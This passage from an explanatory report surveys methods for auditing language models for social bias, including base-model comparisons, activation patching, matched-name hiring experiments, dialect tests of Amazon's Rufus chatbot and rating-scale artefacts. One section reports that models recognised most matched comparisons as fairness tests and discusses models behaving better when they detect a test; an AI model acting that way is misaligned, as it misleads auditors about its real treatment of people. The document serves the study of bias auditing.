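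They then generated more than three million texts with the base model and two further-trained versions. Women were underrepresented in the training data relative to the US workforce, and slightly more so in the base model's texts. Further training raised women's share but did not remove the stereotyped pattern across occupations. The counting method is crude because it cannot determine whether "he" in a sentence about a nurse refers to the nurse or a patient.

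Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance. For example, if two words each appear in 1% of passages, they would appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.04%, that is four times the chance rate, and the measure is the logarithm of four. The models tended to prefer stereotypes whose words often appeared together in their own training text. This correlation was absent before training and was consistently significant from 2,000 training steps onwards.

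Removing the source that seems responsible for a bias may not fix it. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both benchmarks, but moved the two race scores in opposite directions. Two models, each trained on a different collection, preferred the stereotype in 61.0% and 61.9% of StereoSet pairs, while a model trained on a mixture of the two collections did so in 63.5%. Random seeds could explain part of that small gap, but the results don't support the idea that an auditor can estimate a model's bias by adding up the biases of its sources.

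The data for further training can be equally misleading. Gadhia and colleagues searched the 2.1 million example exchanges used in the first stage of OLMo 3's further training. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations appeared more often with men. An auditor relying on this search would not have predicted the model's shift towards women.

### Reading and altering internal signals

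As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a set of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for patterns in them that correspond to a concept, including one that never appears in the answer. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) uses this approach to study what a model represents about its user. A bank's auditor could use it to check whether the chatbot infers a customer's background from their spelling or address. But finding this information inside the model doesn't show that it affects whether the customer gets a refund.

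To test for an effect, the auditor has to change the activations and see what happens. Yahia and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They ran a pair of sentences through the model and saved all the activations.
2. They ran the pair again after adding random noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", which disrupted the cue for the stereotype.
3. They repeated the noisy run but restored one saved activation at a time.

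If restoring an activation brings the stereotype back, that part of the model helps to produce it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the preference for the stereotype is 0.20 in the original run, 0.05 with noise and 0.17 after restoring one activation. Restoring the activation recovers 0.12 of the lost 0.15, or 80%.

The researchers also transplanted activations between base models and their further-trained versions, in both directions. The transplants restored the stereotype about as well as the model's own activations did. This is good evidence that the two versions represent these stereotypes in much the same way, at least in the three small model families tested. Further training changed the strength of the preference modestly and inconsistently. For stereotypes about professions, the preference rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

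### Open and hidden bias

These results fit an earlier finding that what a chatbot says when asked about a group can differ from what it associates with members of that group. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method in which linguists play recordings of two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in Standardized American English, including 2,019 tweets paired with translations of the same meaning, and never mentioned race. They then measured the probability of various adjectives after the words "A person who says this tends to be".

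The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. Overall, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used the other dialect. In murder cases, they sentenced 27.7% and 22.8% to death, respectively.

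Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of training on human ratings by comparing GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the open stereotypes rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while that of the hidden ones barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The two models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the ratings. The trials were also artificial, because a tweet was the only evidence about the defendant.

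More recent models still show hidden bias, but the gap is less uniform. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of words about, for example, careers and families, and had them label each word with a name such as "Ben" or "Julia". A score of 1 means every label follows the stereotype, and 0 means no overall bias. The table shows averages over 15 stereotypes, with and without a setting or prompt that makes the model reason before answering.

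| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. The Claude row compares one model with reasoning on and off. Reasoning did not similarly reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between the word "cause" and unpleasant events. Apsel and Jones therefore think that reasoning interacts specifically with what the models have learned about stereotypes. An auditor can find or miss a hidden bias depending on whether reasoning is on.

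The AI security company Enkrypt AI tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models expressed flattering stereotypes more readily than insulting ones. In a fill-in-the-blank task about Indian castes, they refused 8.7% of prompts with negative descriptions, such as "polluted", but 1.0% of those with positive ones, such as "pure".

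Kumar and colleagues also claim that models resist stereotypes in open tests and reproduce them in hidden ones, but their figures are mixed. When the models chose between two groups in an open decision task rather than refusing, they picked the stereotyped option 98% of the time, compared with 82% when completing sentences. The study provides stronger evidence that results depend on the task than that hidden tests always reveal more stereotyping.

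These two 2026 studies show that finished assistants can have biases that direct questions miss. Neither study examined the base models behind the commercial products, so they don't show that further training hid those biases. The evidence that further training hides biases comes mostly from small open models.

### Does bias in the base model predict bias in the application?

The best-known study to find no correlation between bias measured in a model and bias in its applications predates today's chatbots. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) studied word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words and serve as input to other programs. A standard test measures whether, for instance, male words lie closer to words about careers and female words to words about family.

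The researchers made many versions of the embeddings, some more biased than the originals and some less. They used each version to build a program that either worked out whom a pronoun referred to or detected hate speech, in English or Spanish. Then they compared each version's bias with the gap in the program's performance between groups. In most conditions they found no correlation or a negative one, and they advised researchers to test applications directly.

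Part of the problem was that the two measurements often concerned different things. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a measure of a model's internal bias correlated strongly with bias in a task when both used the same dataset, but the correlation disappeared when the internal measure used another dataset. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the work of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues with matching words in both measurements. This time there was a moderate to high correlation for pronouns, but still little or none for hate speech. Mismatched measurements therefore explain some of the negative results, but not all.

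In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple found a much closer connection in newer models. They used sentences that contain two occupations and a pronoun. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They measured this in both the model's ordinary text prediction and its answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two was at least 0.94 in every model.

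Most of the models that the study calls base models had already received further training, but the researchers also tested true base versions of Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B. The correlation was at least 0.96 between text prediction and prompted answers, and at least 0.98 between each base model and its further-trained version. In a separate question-answering test, correlations were weaker for some other characteristics, such as nationality and sexual orientation, with the lowest at 0.42 and 0.47. An earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), found that the correlation stayed above 0.9 even when researchers prompted the model to promote gender equality.

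These correlations are easy to misread because they reflect the pattern of bias, not its size. Suppose a model's bias is 60% for carpenters, 40% for drivers and 20% for clerks, and further training reduces these to 6%, 4% and 2%. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the bias has fallen by nine-tenths. Similarly, in the Apple study, Llama 3 70B's average bias fell from 22% in text prediction to 10% in answers to questions, but the correlation was still 0.94.

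The early and later studies also answered different questions, so both could be right. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues asked whether less biased embeddings lead to a less biased program. Sivakumar and colleagues asked whether occupations that lean male or female in a model's text prediction lean the same way in its answers. The technology matters too, because the earlier researchers trained a new program on top of the embeddings, whereas prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged.

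There is little direct evidence that reducing a model's underlying bias makes its decisions fairer. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that a method for removing gender associations from language models also made their decisions fairer. However, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether eight served models associated certain Chilean surnames with high social status and whether they favoured people with those names. Gemini 3.6 Flash made one of the strongest associations, yet the names had almost no effect on its decisions about students, job applicants, researchers and people seeking legal aid. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and favouritism was 0.20, but with so few models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

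The results may disagree partly because the tests gave the models different amounts of relevant information. Abdullah X provided four kinds of legitimate evidence about every applicant, while the dialect study provided only a tweet for each defendant. In a more direct comparison, Sivakumar and colleagues found that the average bias of Llama 3 8B's answers was 49% when a sentence's grammar left it unclear whom the pronoun meant, but 7% when the grammar made it clear. A stereotype may therefore have little effect when a bank's chatbot applies a clear refund rule, but matter when the bank tells the chatbot to use its judgement.

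Instructions can also change the outcome. Sivakumar and colleagues told models that most people in various occupations were of the opposite gender to the stereotype. This reversed the pattern of bias in Llama 3 8B, but a strong version of the same instruction left the correlation at 0.87 in Falcon 40B. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a system prompt will correct a biased model, or that it will have no effect.

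Bias in a base model is a good reason to look for the same bias in the application, especially where the application makes decisions with little information. It is a poor basis for estimating how much harm customers will suffer. Finding no problem in the base model doesn't clear the product either, because further training can make a problem worse, as it did with sycophancy. None of these studies traced a bias from a base model into a commercial product with its own search tools, filters and system prompt.

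### Which base models outsiders can obtain

Most of the evidence comes from a small group of models because few others can be tested this way. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 are the most useful to an auditor, since the Allen Institute for AI publishes their training data and checkpoints from several stages.

| Models | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 | Base models, later checkpoints and training data |
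| Pythia | Base models, checkpoints from pre-training and training data |
| Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2, Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B | Base models and further-trained versions |
| Larger models in the latest Qwen generations | Further-trained versions only |
| Leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models | Served models only |

The entry for the latest Qwen models, taken from *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), shows that a company can publish a model's weights without publishing the base model. An auditor can still study the internal signals of such a model but cannot tell what further training changed.

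### The argument over deeper access

Outsiders can therefore run these tests on the most widely used chatbots only if the provider agrees. Casper and colleagues argue that serious audits need white-box access, and the methods above support part of their case. Ordinary conversations can't show whether a bias began in pre-training or which activations produce it. Even probability scoring can be difficult, because providers may restrict access to the probabilities. OpenAI's restrictions often prevented Hofmann and colleagues from obtaining the ones they needed from GPT-4.

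One objection to deeper access is that it is expensive and may not be the best use of an auditor's budget, as Goyal and colleagues' fairness experiment suggests. Open weights don't remove the expense. Yahia and colleagues left out models above 13 billion parameters because they lacked the hardware, and Thaler and colleagues sampled Dolma partly because of the cost of searching all of it. If the auditor only wants to know whether customers receive unequal refunds, testing the application is cheaper and more direct.

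Cen and Alur note that providers also have trade secrets to protect. Security is another concern, since anyone who stole the weights could train the model to ignore its safety rules. Casper and colleagues respond that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce these risks. For example, an auditor might work on the company's premises or run tests through a special interface without holding a copy of the weights.

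Much of the work in this field could be done without full access. With an API that returned the base model's probabilities, auditors could score stereotypes and compare the base model with the assistant while the weights stayed on the provider's servers. Transplanting activations would require a more elaborate interface. The provider could also build a search tool for the training data that returned only word counts, but auditors would have to trust that it covered all the data.

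## Experiments that change one detail about a person

An outside auditor who cannot obtain a base model can still learn a good deal from the served model by running a matched-prompt test. The auditor sends prompts that are identical except for one detail about a person, such as a name, and compares the answers.

The design comes from experiments in which researchers sent employers paired CVs. In the most famous one, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) found that applicants with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than similar applicants with Black-sounding names. They could not send an employer the same CV twice without raising suspicion, so they used CVs of similar quality. A language model normally keeps no memory of earlier API requests, so an auditor can submit an identical CV under both names.

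### The arithmetic of matched pairs

Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 CVs, each once under name A and once under name B, and asks whether to invite the applicant to interview.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same decision for both applicants | 900 |
| Only applicant A invited | 65 |
| Only applicant B invited | 35 |

The 900 pairs with the same decision don't affect the gap, which is (65 − 35)/1,000, or 3 percentage points in favour of A. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one such experiment to the next, is

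√(65 + 35 − (65 − 35)²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 percentage point. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the gap, from 1 to 5 points. Put another way, if the names made no difference, the 100 pairs with different decisions would split roughly evenly. A split as uneven as 65 to 35 would occur in fewer than one in 250 such experiments.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes differences between the CVs. Suppose the model invites about half of all applicants. If the auditor put A's name on 1,000 CVs and B's name on 1,000 different ones, the standard error of the gap in invitation rates would be about 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

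A gap of zero does not prove that names have no effect. A model that favoured A in 50 pairs and B in 50 others would have no gap, even though one decision in ten changed. The changes might come from the names or from randomness in the model's output. To find out which, the auditor can submit some CVs twice under the same name and see how often the decision changes. The number of prompts and repeats needed depends on how much the model's answers vary.

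The standard error above also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor produced the 1,000 pairs by combining 10 CVs with 100 pairs of names, one unusual CV would affect 100 of the results, and the true uncertainty could be much larger.

### Judging other people

In a third-person audit, the auditor studies how a model describes or judges someone other than the user, such as a job applicant. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Haim, Salinas and Nyarko asked models including GPT-4 for advice about named people, such as when negotiating the price of a car. Names associated with Black women led to the least favourable outcomes. Adding a relevant number to the prompt counteracted the differences between names, which fits the evidence that stereotypes matter most when a model has little other information.

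Hiring experiments by Prasanna Tambe and colleagues produced results in the opposite direction. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes how they first used the adverse impact ratio, a common measure that divides one group's selection rate by another's. It showed some disparities, but the estimates were too imprecise to support firm conclusions. The researchers then gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral versions of résumés and interview transcripts that differed only in names and pronouns.

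Women and members of racial minorities received slightly higher ratings than white men, often by just a few percentage points. The result held when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, or described the district as mostly white instead of diverse. The researchers suggest that developers may have overcorrected an earlier bias during further training. This explanation is plausible, but testing finished models cannot confirm it.

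The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so it is unclear which difference led to their opposite results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested one possible explanation, the format of the question. An earlier study of charitable aid by Lukk had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side.

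Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. In each field, they paired each of 12 profiles with 40 names, five for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four. The experiment took 40,726 requests.

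The reversal did not appear. The researchers had planned 36 comparisons with white applicants, and about two would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, none was significant. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rates for Black and white applicants differed by only 0.2 percentage points. On the five-point scale, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white applicants, about half the advantage in the charity study.

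A test can also find nothing because it is too weak. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by adding artificial disparities to the medical rankings. When they added a disparity of 0.50, they measured 0.48, but they could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. After collecting more hiring data, they could rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the biggest one in the charity study, but they could not rule one out in lending or medicine. The results are therefore good evidence against large name effects in these five models, but not against small ones. Twelve profiles per field is also a small sample to generalise from.

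The researchers also caught an error in their own work. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring test, Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points. But the Black and white names in that subset belonged to different applications, and those with Black names had been weaker from the start, averaging 2.96 compared with 3.39. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points. Auditors who sample from a matched experiment therefore have to check that the sample is still matched.

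### When the model recognises the test

Four CVs that differ only in the name look very much like a test of discrimination. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the auditor will underestimate its bias. Lukk reported disparities several times larger when the prompts disguised the comparison.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that models always gave otherwise identical applicants the same rank, whether they differed in race or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The ties alone therefore do not show that the models were hiding a racial preference. The instructions permitted ties, and a tie is a reasonable answer when the applications are otherwise the same. When the researchers showed the models the requests and asked what they were for, the models described 89% of these comparisons as fairness or bias tests, whether the difference was race or a hobby. The experiment therefore could not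 separate the effect of recognising the test from the effect of identical content.

To disguise the test, the researchers mixed applicants of different quality. They balanced the groups so that applicants of each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place on the list. No single prompt looked like a comparison of races, and the models no longer gave ties. The researchers could still calculate the effect of race across all the prompts.

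Measuring whether the disguise worked was difficult. In a multiple-choice question, the models labelled 70% of the disguised prompts as fairness tests, but they also gave that label to 74% of the prompts in which all the names came from one group, so the options had probably suggested the answer. When the models had to describe the purpose in their own words, they mentioned fairness only 2% of the time.

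The order in which applicants were listed affected their rank about as much as any demographic difference did. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions on average. An auditor who always listed Emily before Lakisha could therefore mistake the effect of list order for an effect of race.

### Letting the model invent the person

Auditors can also avoid an obvious test by asking the model for a story. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on *BBQ*, a standard multiple-choice benchmark for social bias. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) examined what such models write without a set of answers to choose from. Most of the researchers work at Giskard AI, a company that tests AI systems.

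Each prompt specified one characteristic of a story's main character, such as a religion or an income level, and left the model to invent the rest. The prompts combined 79 characteristics with 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Native speakers translated the material into ten languages. The 23 models tested produced about 650,000 stories of roughly 200 words each. Three language models then extracted the character's gender, occupation, education and other attributes from each story.

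The researchers looked for pairs of characteristics that occurred together unusually often. Their measure, called lift, is

P(*b* given *a*) / P(*b*),

where *a* is the characteristic in the prompt and *b* is one the model added. Suppose 10% of all characters work in the arts, but 40% of non-binary characters do. The lift is 4. The researchers kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2, which gave them 1,580 associations across all the models and languages.

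Many of the associations were harmless, such as a link between farm work and living in the countryside. To identify the harmful ones, the researchers asked 247 people in the UK whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. They counted an association as harmful if the median answer was at least 4 on a five-point scale. By this standard, every model produced harmful associations, from about 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash.

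| Characteristic in the prompt | What the model tended to add | Models, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | A job in the arts or creative industries | 23 |
| Jewish | A job in finance | 12 |
| High income | Jewish | 10 |
| Woman | An administrative job | 3 |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, which suggests a common source, perhaps similar training data.

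About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages, so an audit only in English would miss many of them. Stories in English often portrayed Latin American immigrants as poorly educated, while the link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost exclusively in languages that the researchers connect with developing countries.

Models produced fewer harmful associations when instructed to avoid stereotypes, but not when encouraged to create diverse and inclusive characters.

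*StereoTales* gives strong evidence that models with excellent scores on multiple-choice tests can still write stereotyped stories. It gives weaker evidence of how much harm the stories do, because the lift compares them with one another, not with real populations. The panel was also 90% white and lived in one country, so it may have missed stereotypes that matter to readers of Hindi or Arabic.

### How a model treats the person asking

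The bank's chatbot might give brisk, useful answers to one customer and vague ones to another, even if it never describes a customer in a stereotyped way. A first-person audit looks for such differences by changing what the model can infer about its user.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou et al., 2024), an influential OpenAI audit, compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests from users with different names. The researchers used a language model to look for patterns, so they could study real conversations without having people read them. OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of the name-based differences in answers reflected a harmful stereotype. The company was auditing its own product, and the finding covers only the effect of a user's name.

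*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) generalises this approach into what it calls Situated Interaction Auditing. It distinguishes three kinds of signal a user may give, each of which poses different difficulties for auditors.

| Signal | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Names and other surface markers | A user called María Quispe | The name suggests both ethnicity and social class. |
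| Writing style and dialect | A request in African American English | The wording of the request changes along with the signal. |
| Stated identity | "I go to church" | The detail may be relevant to the answer, or may trigger safeguards that a subtler signal would not. |

They also propose five principles for designing an audit:

1. **Semantic equivalence:** Every version of a prompt should ask for the same thing. With names, the request can be word for word the same, but with dialects only the meaning can match.
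2. **Ecological validity:** The signals should resemble those that real users give.
3. **Multi-signal analysis:** Auditors should test signals both separately and together, since a user's name and writing style may have a different effect in combination.
4. **Realistic interaction design:** The requests should reflect how people use chatbots, with several turns of conversation where possible.
5. **Diverse outcome measurement:** Auditors should measure several aspects of an answer, such as its tone, content and complexity, and choose the measures in advance.

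The principles can conflict. People from different backgrounds phrase the same request differently, so an auditor who keeps the wording fixed loses some realism. Abeliuk and colleagues accept this trade-off and ask auditors to state which side they chose.

### A test with Chilean names

Abeliuk and colleagues tested their framework with names that Chileans associate with high or low social status. Each prompt began with the Spanish for "My name is", followed by a full name and a request for advice. The requests covered nine areas, including health, law and employment, with three requests in each. To study status, the researchers used 118 names with GPT-4o mini and two Qwen models.

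Most differences were small, and the clearest were in GPT-4o mini's advice on employment. The researchers expressed the differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Answers to users with high-status names were more positive in tone (*d* = 0.48), and a language model used as a grader rated them as more helpful (*d* = 0.26). Users with low-status names received more hedges, such as "perhaps", and more emphatic words, such as "definitely", a style that Abeliuk and colleagues describe as patronising.

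The other models did not show this pattern. Qwen-2.5 responded more positively to users with low-status names (*d* = −0.37), while Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone, hedging or emphasis. Auditors therefore have little basis for predicting even the direction of bias in one model from a finding about another.

Two features of the design weaken the conclusion that GPT-4o mini responded to social class. Each of the four groups had only one first name, such as Agustina for high-status women and Byron for low-status men, so the model may have responded to something particular about those names. Many of the low-status surnames are also Mapuche, Chile's largest Indigenous people, so the test cannot separate class from ethnicity. Abeliuk and colleagues regard such mixtures as part of what real names convey. That is reasonable if the auditor wants to know how users with those names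 fare, but the mixture makes it harder to identify the cause of any difference.

The employment results also come from only three questions. The study made roughly 300 comparisons of status across all the areas, measures and models, and about 15 of these would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. The difference in tone passed a much stricter threshold. The difference in helpfulness is less certain, because human raters agreed only weakly about which answers were helpful.

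### Dialect and Amazon's shopping chatbot

Names are easy to change, but a chatbot doesn't always receive its user's name, whereas every message has a writing style. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested whether Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus worked equally well in different dialects of English. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system serves some people worse than others.

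The researchers began with questions that Amazon had suggested or said its customers were asking. They used Multi-VALUE, a program based on linguists' records of English dialects, to rewrite the questions in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made the original and rewritten questions less formal by removing capitalization, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typing errors. This gave them 720 prompts, which they entered by hand into Amazon's mobile app.

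They recorded whether each answer was incorrect and whether Rufus said it was unsure. Prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English led to significantly more incorrect answers than the standard American versions. Rufus also said it was unsure more often when prompts were in Indian or Singaporean English. Typing errors worsened the answers more in these dialects than in standard English.

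A large share of the failures occurred when questions left out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English can do. When the researchers asked about a particular product with the verb included, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases (6%). When they left it out, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus failed in 25 of 36 cases (69%) because it searched for other products instead of answering.

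This result is more useful to a developer than a general bias score. It shows which people Rufus served badly and what went wrong, and it suggests training the chatbot on the missing verb as a remedy. It also concerns a real product, including its product search, not just the model inside it.

The test has limits because software converted the questions into each dialect. Harvey and colleagues say it provides evidence of bias against text in African American English, not against Black customers, who may write to a chatbot quite differently. The program left some questions unchanged when converting them to Chicano English, which would have made any disadvantage harder to detect.

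Typing 720 questions into an app is slow, so the researchers also built an imitation of Rufus. They combined GPT-4o mini with a system prompt that someone had posted online and claimed to have extracted from Rufus. The imitation matched the real chatbot more than 90% of the time in whether it expressed uncertainty. But it had no access to Amazon's products, so testing it could not reveal the most serious failure, which was Rufus's incorrect answers about those products.

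Harvey and colleagues also question the paired tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used to find hidden prejudice against African American English. The paid workers who translated the tweets into standard English were told to correct punctuation and spell out acronyms, but they also removed swear words without being asked. In over 10% of the pairs, the original contained more swearing than the translation. Some of the apparent prejudice against the dialect may therefore have been a reaction to informality or profanity. This makes the size of the effect less certain, but it does not rule out an effect of dialect.

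### When different cues give different answers

Auditors often choose one signal to stand in for a whole group, but the result can be fragile. For example, in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a yes-or-no health question. The model answered yes when it had no information about the user.

| How the model learned the user's gender | Answer to a woman | Answer to a man |
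|---|---|---|
| The user stated it | No | No |
| The user gave a name | No | Yes |
| Earlier conversations hinted at it | Yes | Yes |

An auditor would report a difference between men and women when using names, but not when using either of the other two signals. This is only one example, but Weeber and colleagues found similar problems in more than ten million answers from seven models. The signals generally affected the answers similarly, but they differed enough to change some conclusions about bias.

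In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models with 14.8 million prompts. Users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law, and the right answer never depended on their race or gender. The researchers signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement.

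For each question, they measured how much a signal changed the model's answer compared with no signal. They then calculated the correlation between different signals' effects across questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that two signals had the same pattern of effects.

| Signals compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
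| Same race, earlier conversations and other signals | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other signals | 0.49 |
| Black and white users, same kind of signal | 0.98 |

The model's answers depended more on the kind of signal than on the race it was meant to convey. This may be partly because the researchers introduced the user's name with the same line of text, whether the name was Tyrone or one more common among white Americans. If that line itself changed the model's answers, it would have changed them similarly for both groups.

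Conclusions about bias also varied with how race was signalled. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little average difference between Black and white users, but dialect and explicit statements often produced a larger one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

Matched-prompt tests are still useful, but these findings narrow what their results mean. An auditor who changes a name measures the effect of that name. To claim that a model treats Black users differently, the auditor needs to test several signals of race and either find consistent results or clearly explain why they differ.

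Unrealistic prompts can exaggerate bias as well as hide it. Weeber and colleagues found that explicit statements of identity, which are rare in real conversations, tended to produce larger differences than subtler signals. For the bank's chatbot, a sensible auditor would start with the signals it actually receives, such as the name on the account and the customer's writing style.

### False patterns from rating scales

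A well-designed comparison can still mislead if the model has to answer on a short scale. Suppose a model's underlying judgements of two applicants are 3.4 and 3.6. On a scale of whole numbers, they receive 3 and 4, so a difference of 0.2 becomes a full point. If the judgements are 3.6 and 4.4, both applicants receive 4 and a difference of 0.8 disappears. Over many varied CVs, such errors tend to even out in the average gap, but they are harder to remove when an auditor asks whether the gap is larger for some people than for others.

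The ends of a rating scale can also hide discrimination. Suppose a certain name lowers every applicant's score by half a point. An average applicant might score 3.5 without that name and 3 with it, so the auditor sees the gap. An excellent applicant would score 5.5 and 5, but if the scale stops at 5, both versions get a 5. The auditor could wrongly conclude that the model discriminates only against average applicants.

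Survey researchers have a standard way to check whether the ends of a rating scale have hidden an effect. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of attitudes to policy risks, used a Tobit model, a statistical method that treats an answer of 5 as "5 or more" and an answer of 1 as "1 or less", and found no sign of a hidden effect. An auditor could apply the same check to a language model's ratings, or at least report how many answers fall at each end of the scale.

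A grader that rarely gives the lowest score can further narrow the usable range of a scale. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments to them, compared scores from two graders. One rarely gave a zero and scored the control conversations 1.21 on average, compared with 0.29 from the other grader. Its higher control scores left less room for the test conversations to score higher. With this grader, the difference between test and control conversations became negative for two Claude models. The two graders still ranked the chatbots in almost the same order, so the ranking was more trustworthy than the size or direction of any one effect.

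Short scales cause particular problems in studies of intersectional bias, in which a model treats people with a combination of identities differently from what the effects of each identity alone would predict. Suppose a model's underlying anxiety rating is 3.0 for a Hindu man, and being a woman and being Muslim each add 0.3.

| Person | Underlying rating | Recorded rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hindu man | 3.0 | 3 |
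| Hindu woman | 3.3 | 3 |
| Muslim man | 3.3 | 3 |
| Muslim woman | 3.6 | 4 |

In the recorded ratings, neither being Muslim nor being a woman has any effect alone, but together they add a full point. Rounding has made two small effects that add up look like a special bias about Muslim women.

*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often auditors might mistakenly find a special effect of combined identities. The researchers built 150 artificial datasets from real models' answers, removing any such effect but keeping the effect of each identity alone. Any combination that an audit method flagged was therefore a false alarm.

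A common method flags a combination of identities if the model treats it worse than either identity alone. Two separate biases that add up will meet this test, so the method fails even without rounding. It flagged an average of 66 of the 738 combinations in each dataset. Rahul and colleagues instead added up the separate effects and looked for departures from the total. Their method produced an average of 0.09 false alarms per dataset when the answers could take any value.

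Rounding the answers to a questionnaire scale made every method less reliable. With rounding, the new method raised at least one false alarm in 20% of the datasets, four times its intended rate of 5%. Each of the other published methods tested raised one in at least 73%.

Rahul and colleagues then used the method to audit 13 open models with 10,000 invented Indian personas, who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion. On average, the method flagged 3.0% of the combinations, compared with 7.1% for the common rule under the same statistical test. Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation stood out in every model. When the researchers changed only these identities in a persona, the effect appeared again in all 13 models, but its direction depended on the prompt's wording.

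## Repeated querying and varied wording

If Rahul and colleagues had tried only one wording of their prompt, they would have reported the direction of the bias with too much confidence. A single answer to one prompt is even weaker evidence, because the same prompt may get a different answer by chance on the next run. Another wording of the same question may also make a harmful answer more likely on every run. Repeating a prompt reduces the error from chance, but measuring the effect of wording requires testing several wordings.

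### Dividing a budget between prompts and repeats

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often the bank's chatbot gives harmful advice when customers ask whether to take out a high-interest loan to clear an overdraft. Customers word this question in many ways. The auditor collects *m* wordings, sends each one *k* times, and calculates the share of answers that are harmful. If the wordings are a random sample of what customers write, and the runs are independent, the variance of the estimated harm rate is

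*B*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*).

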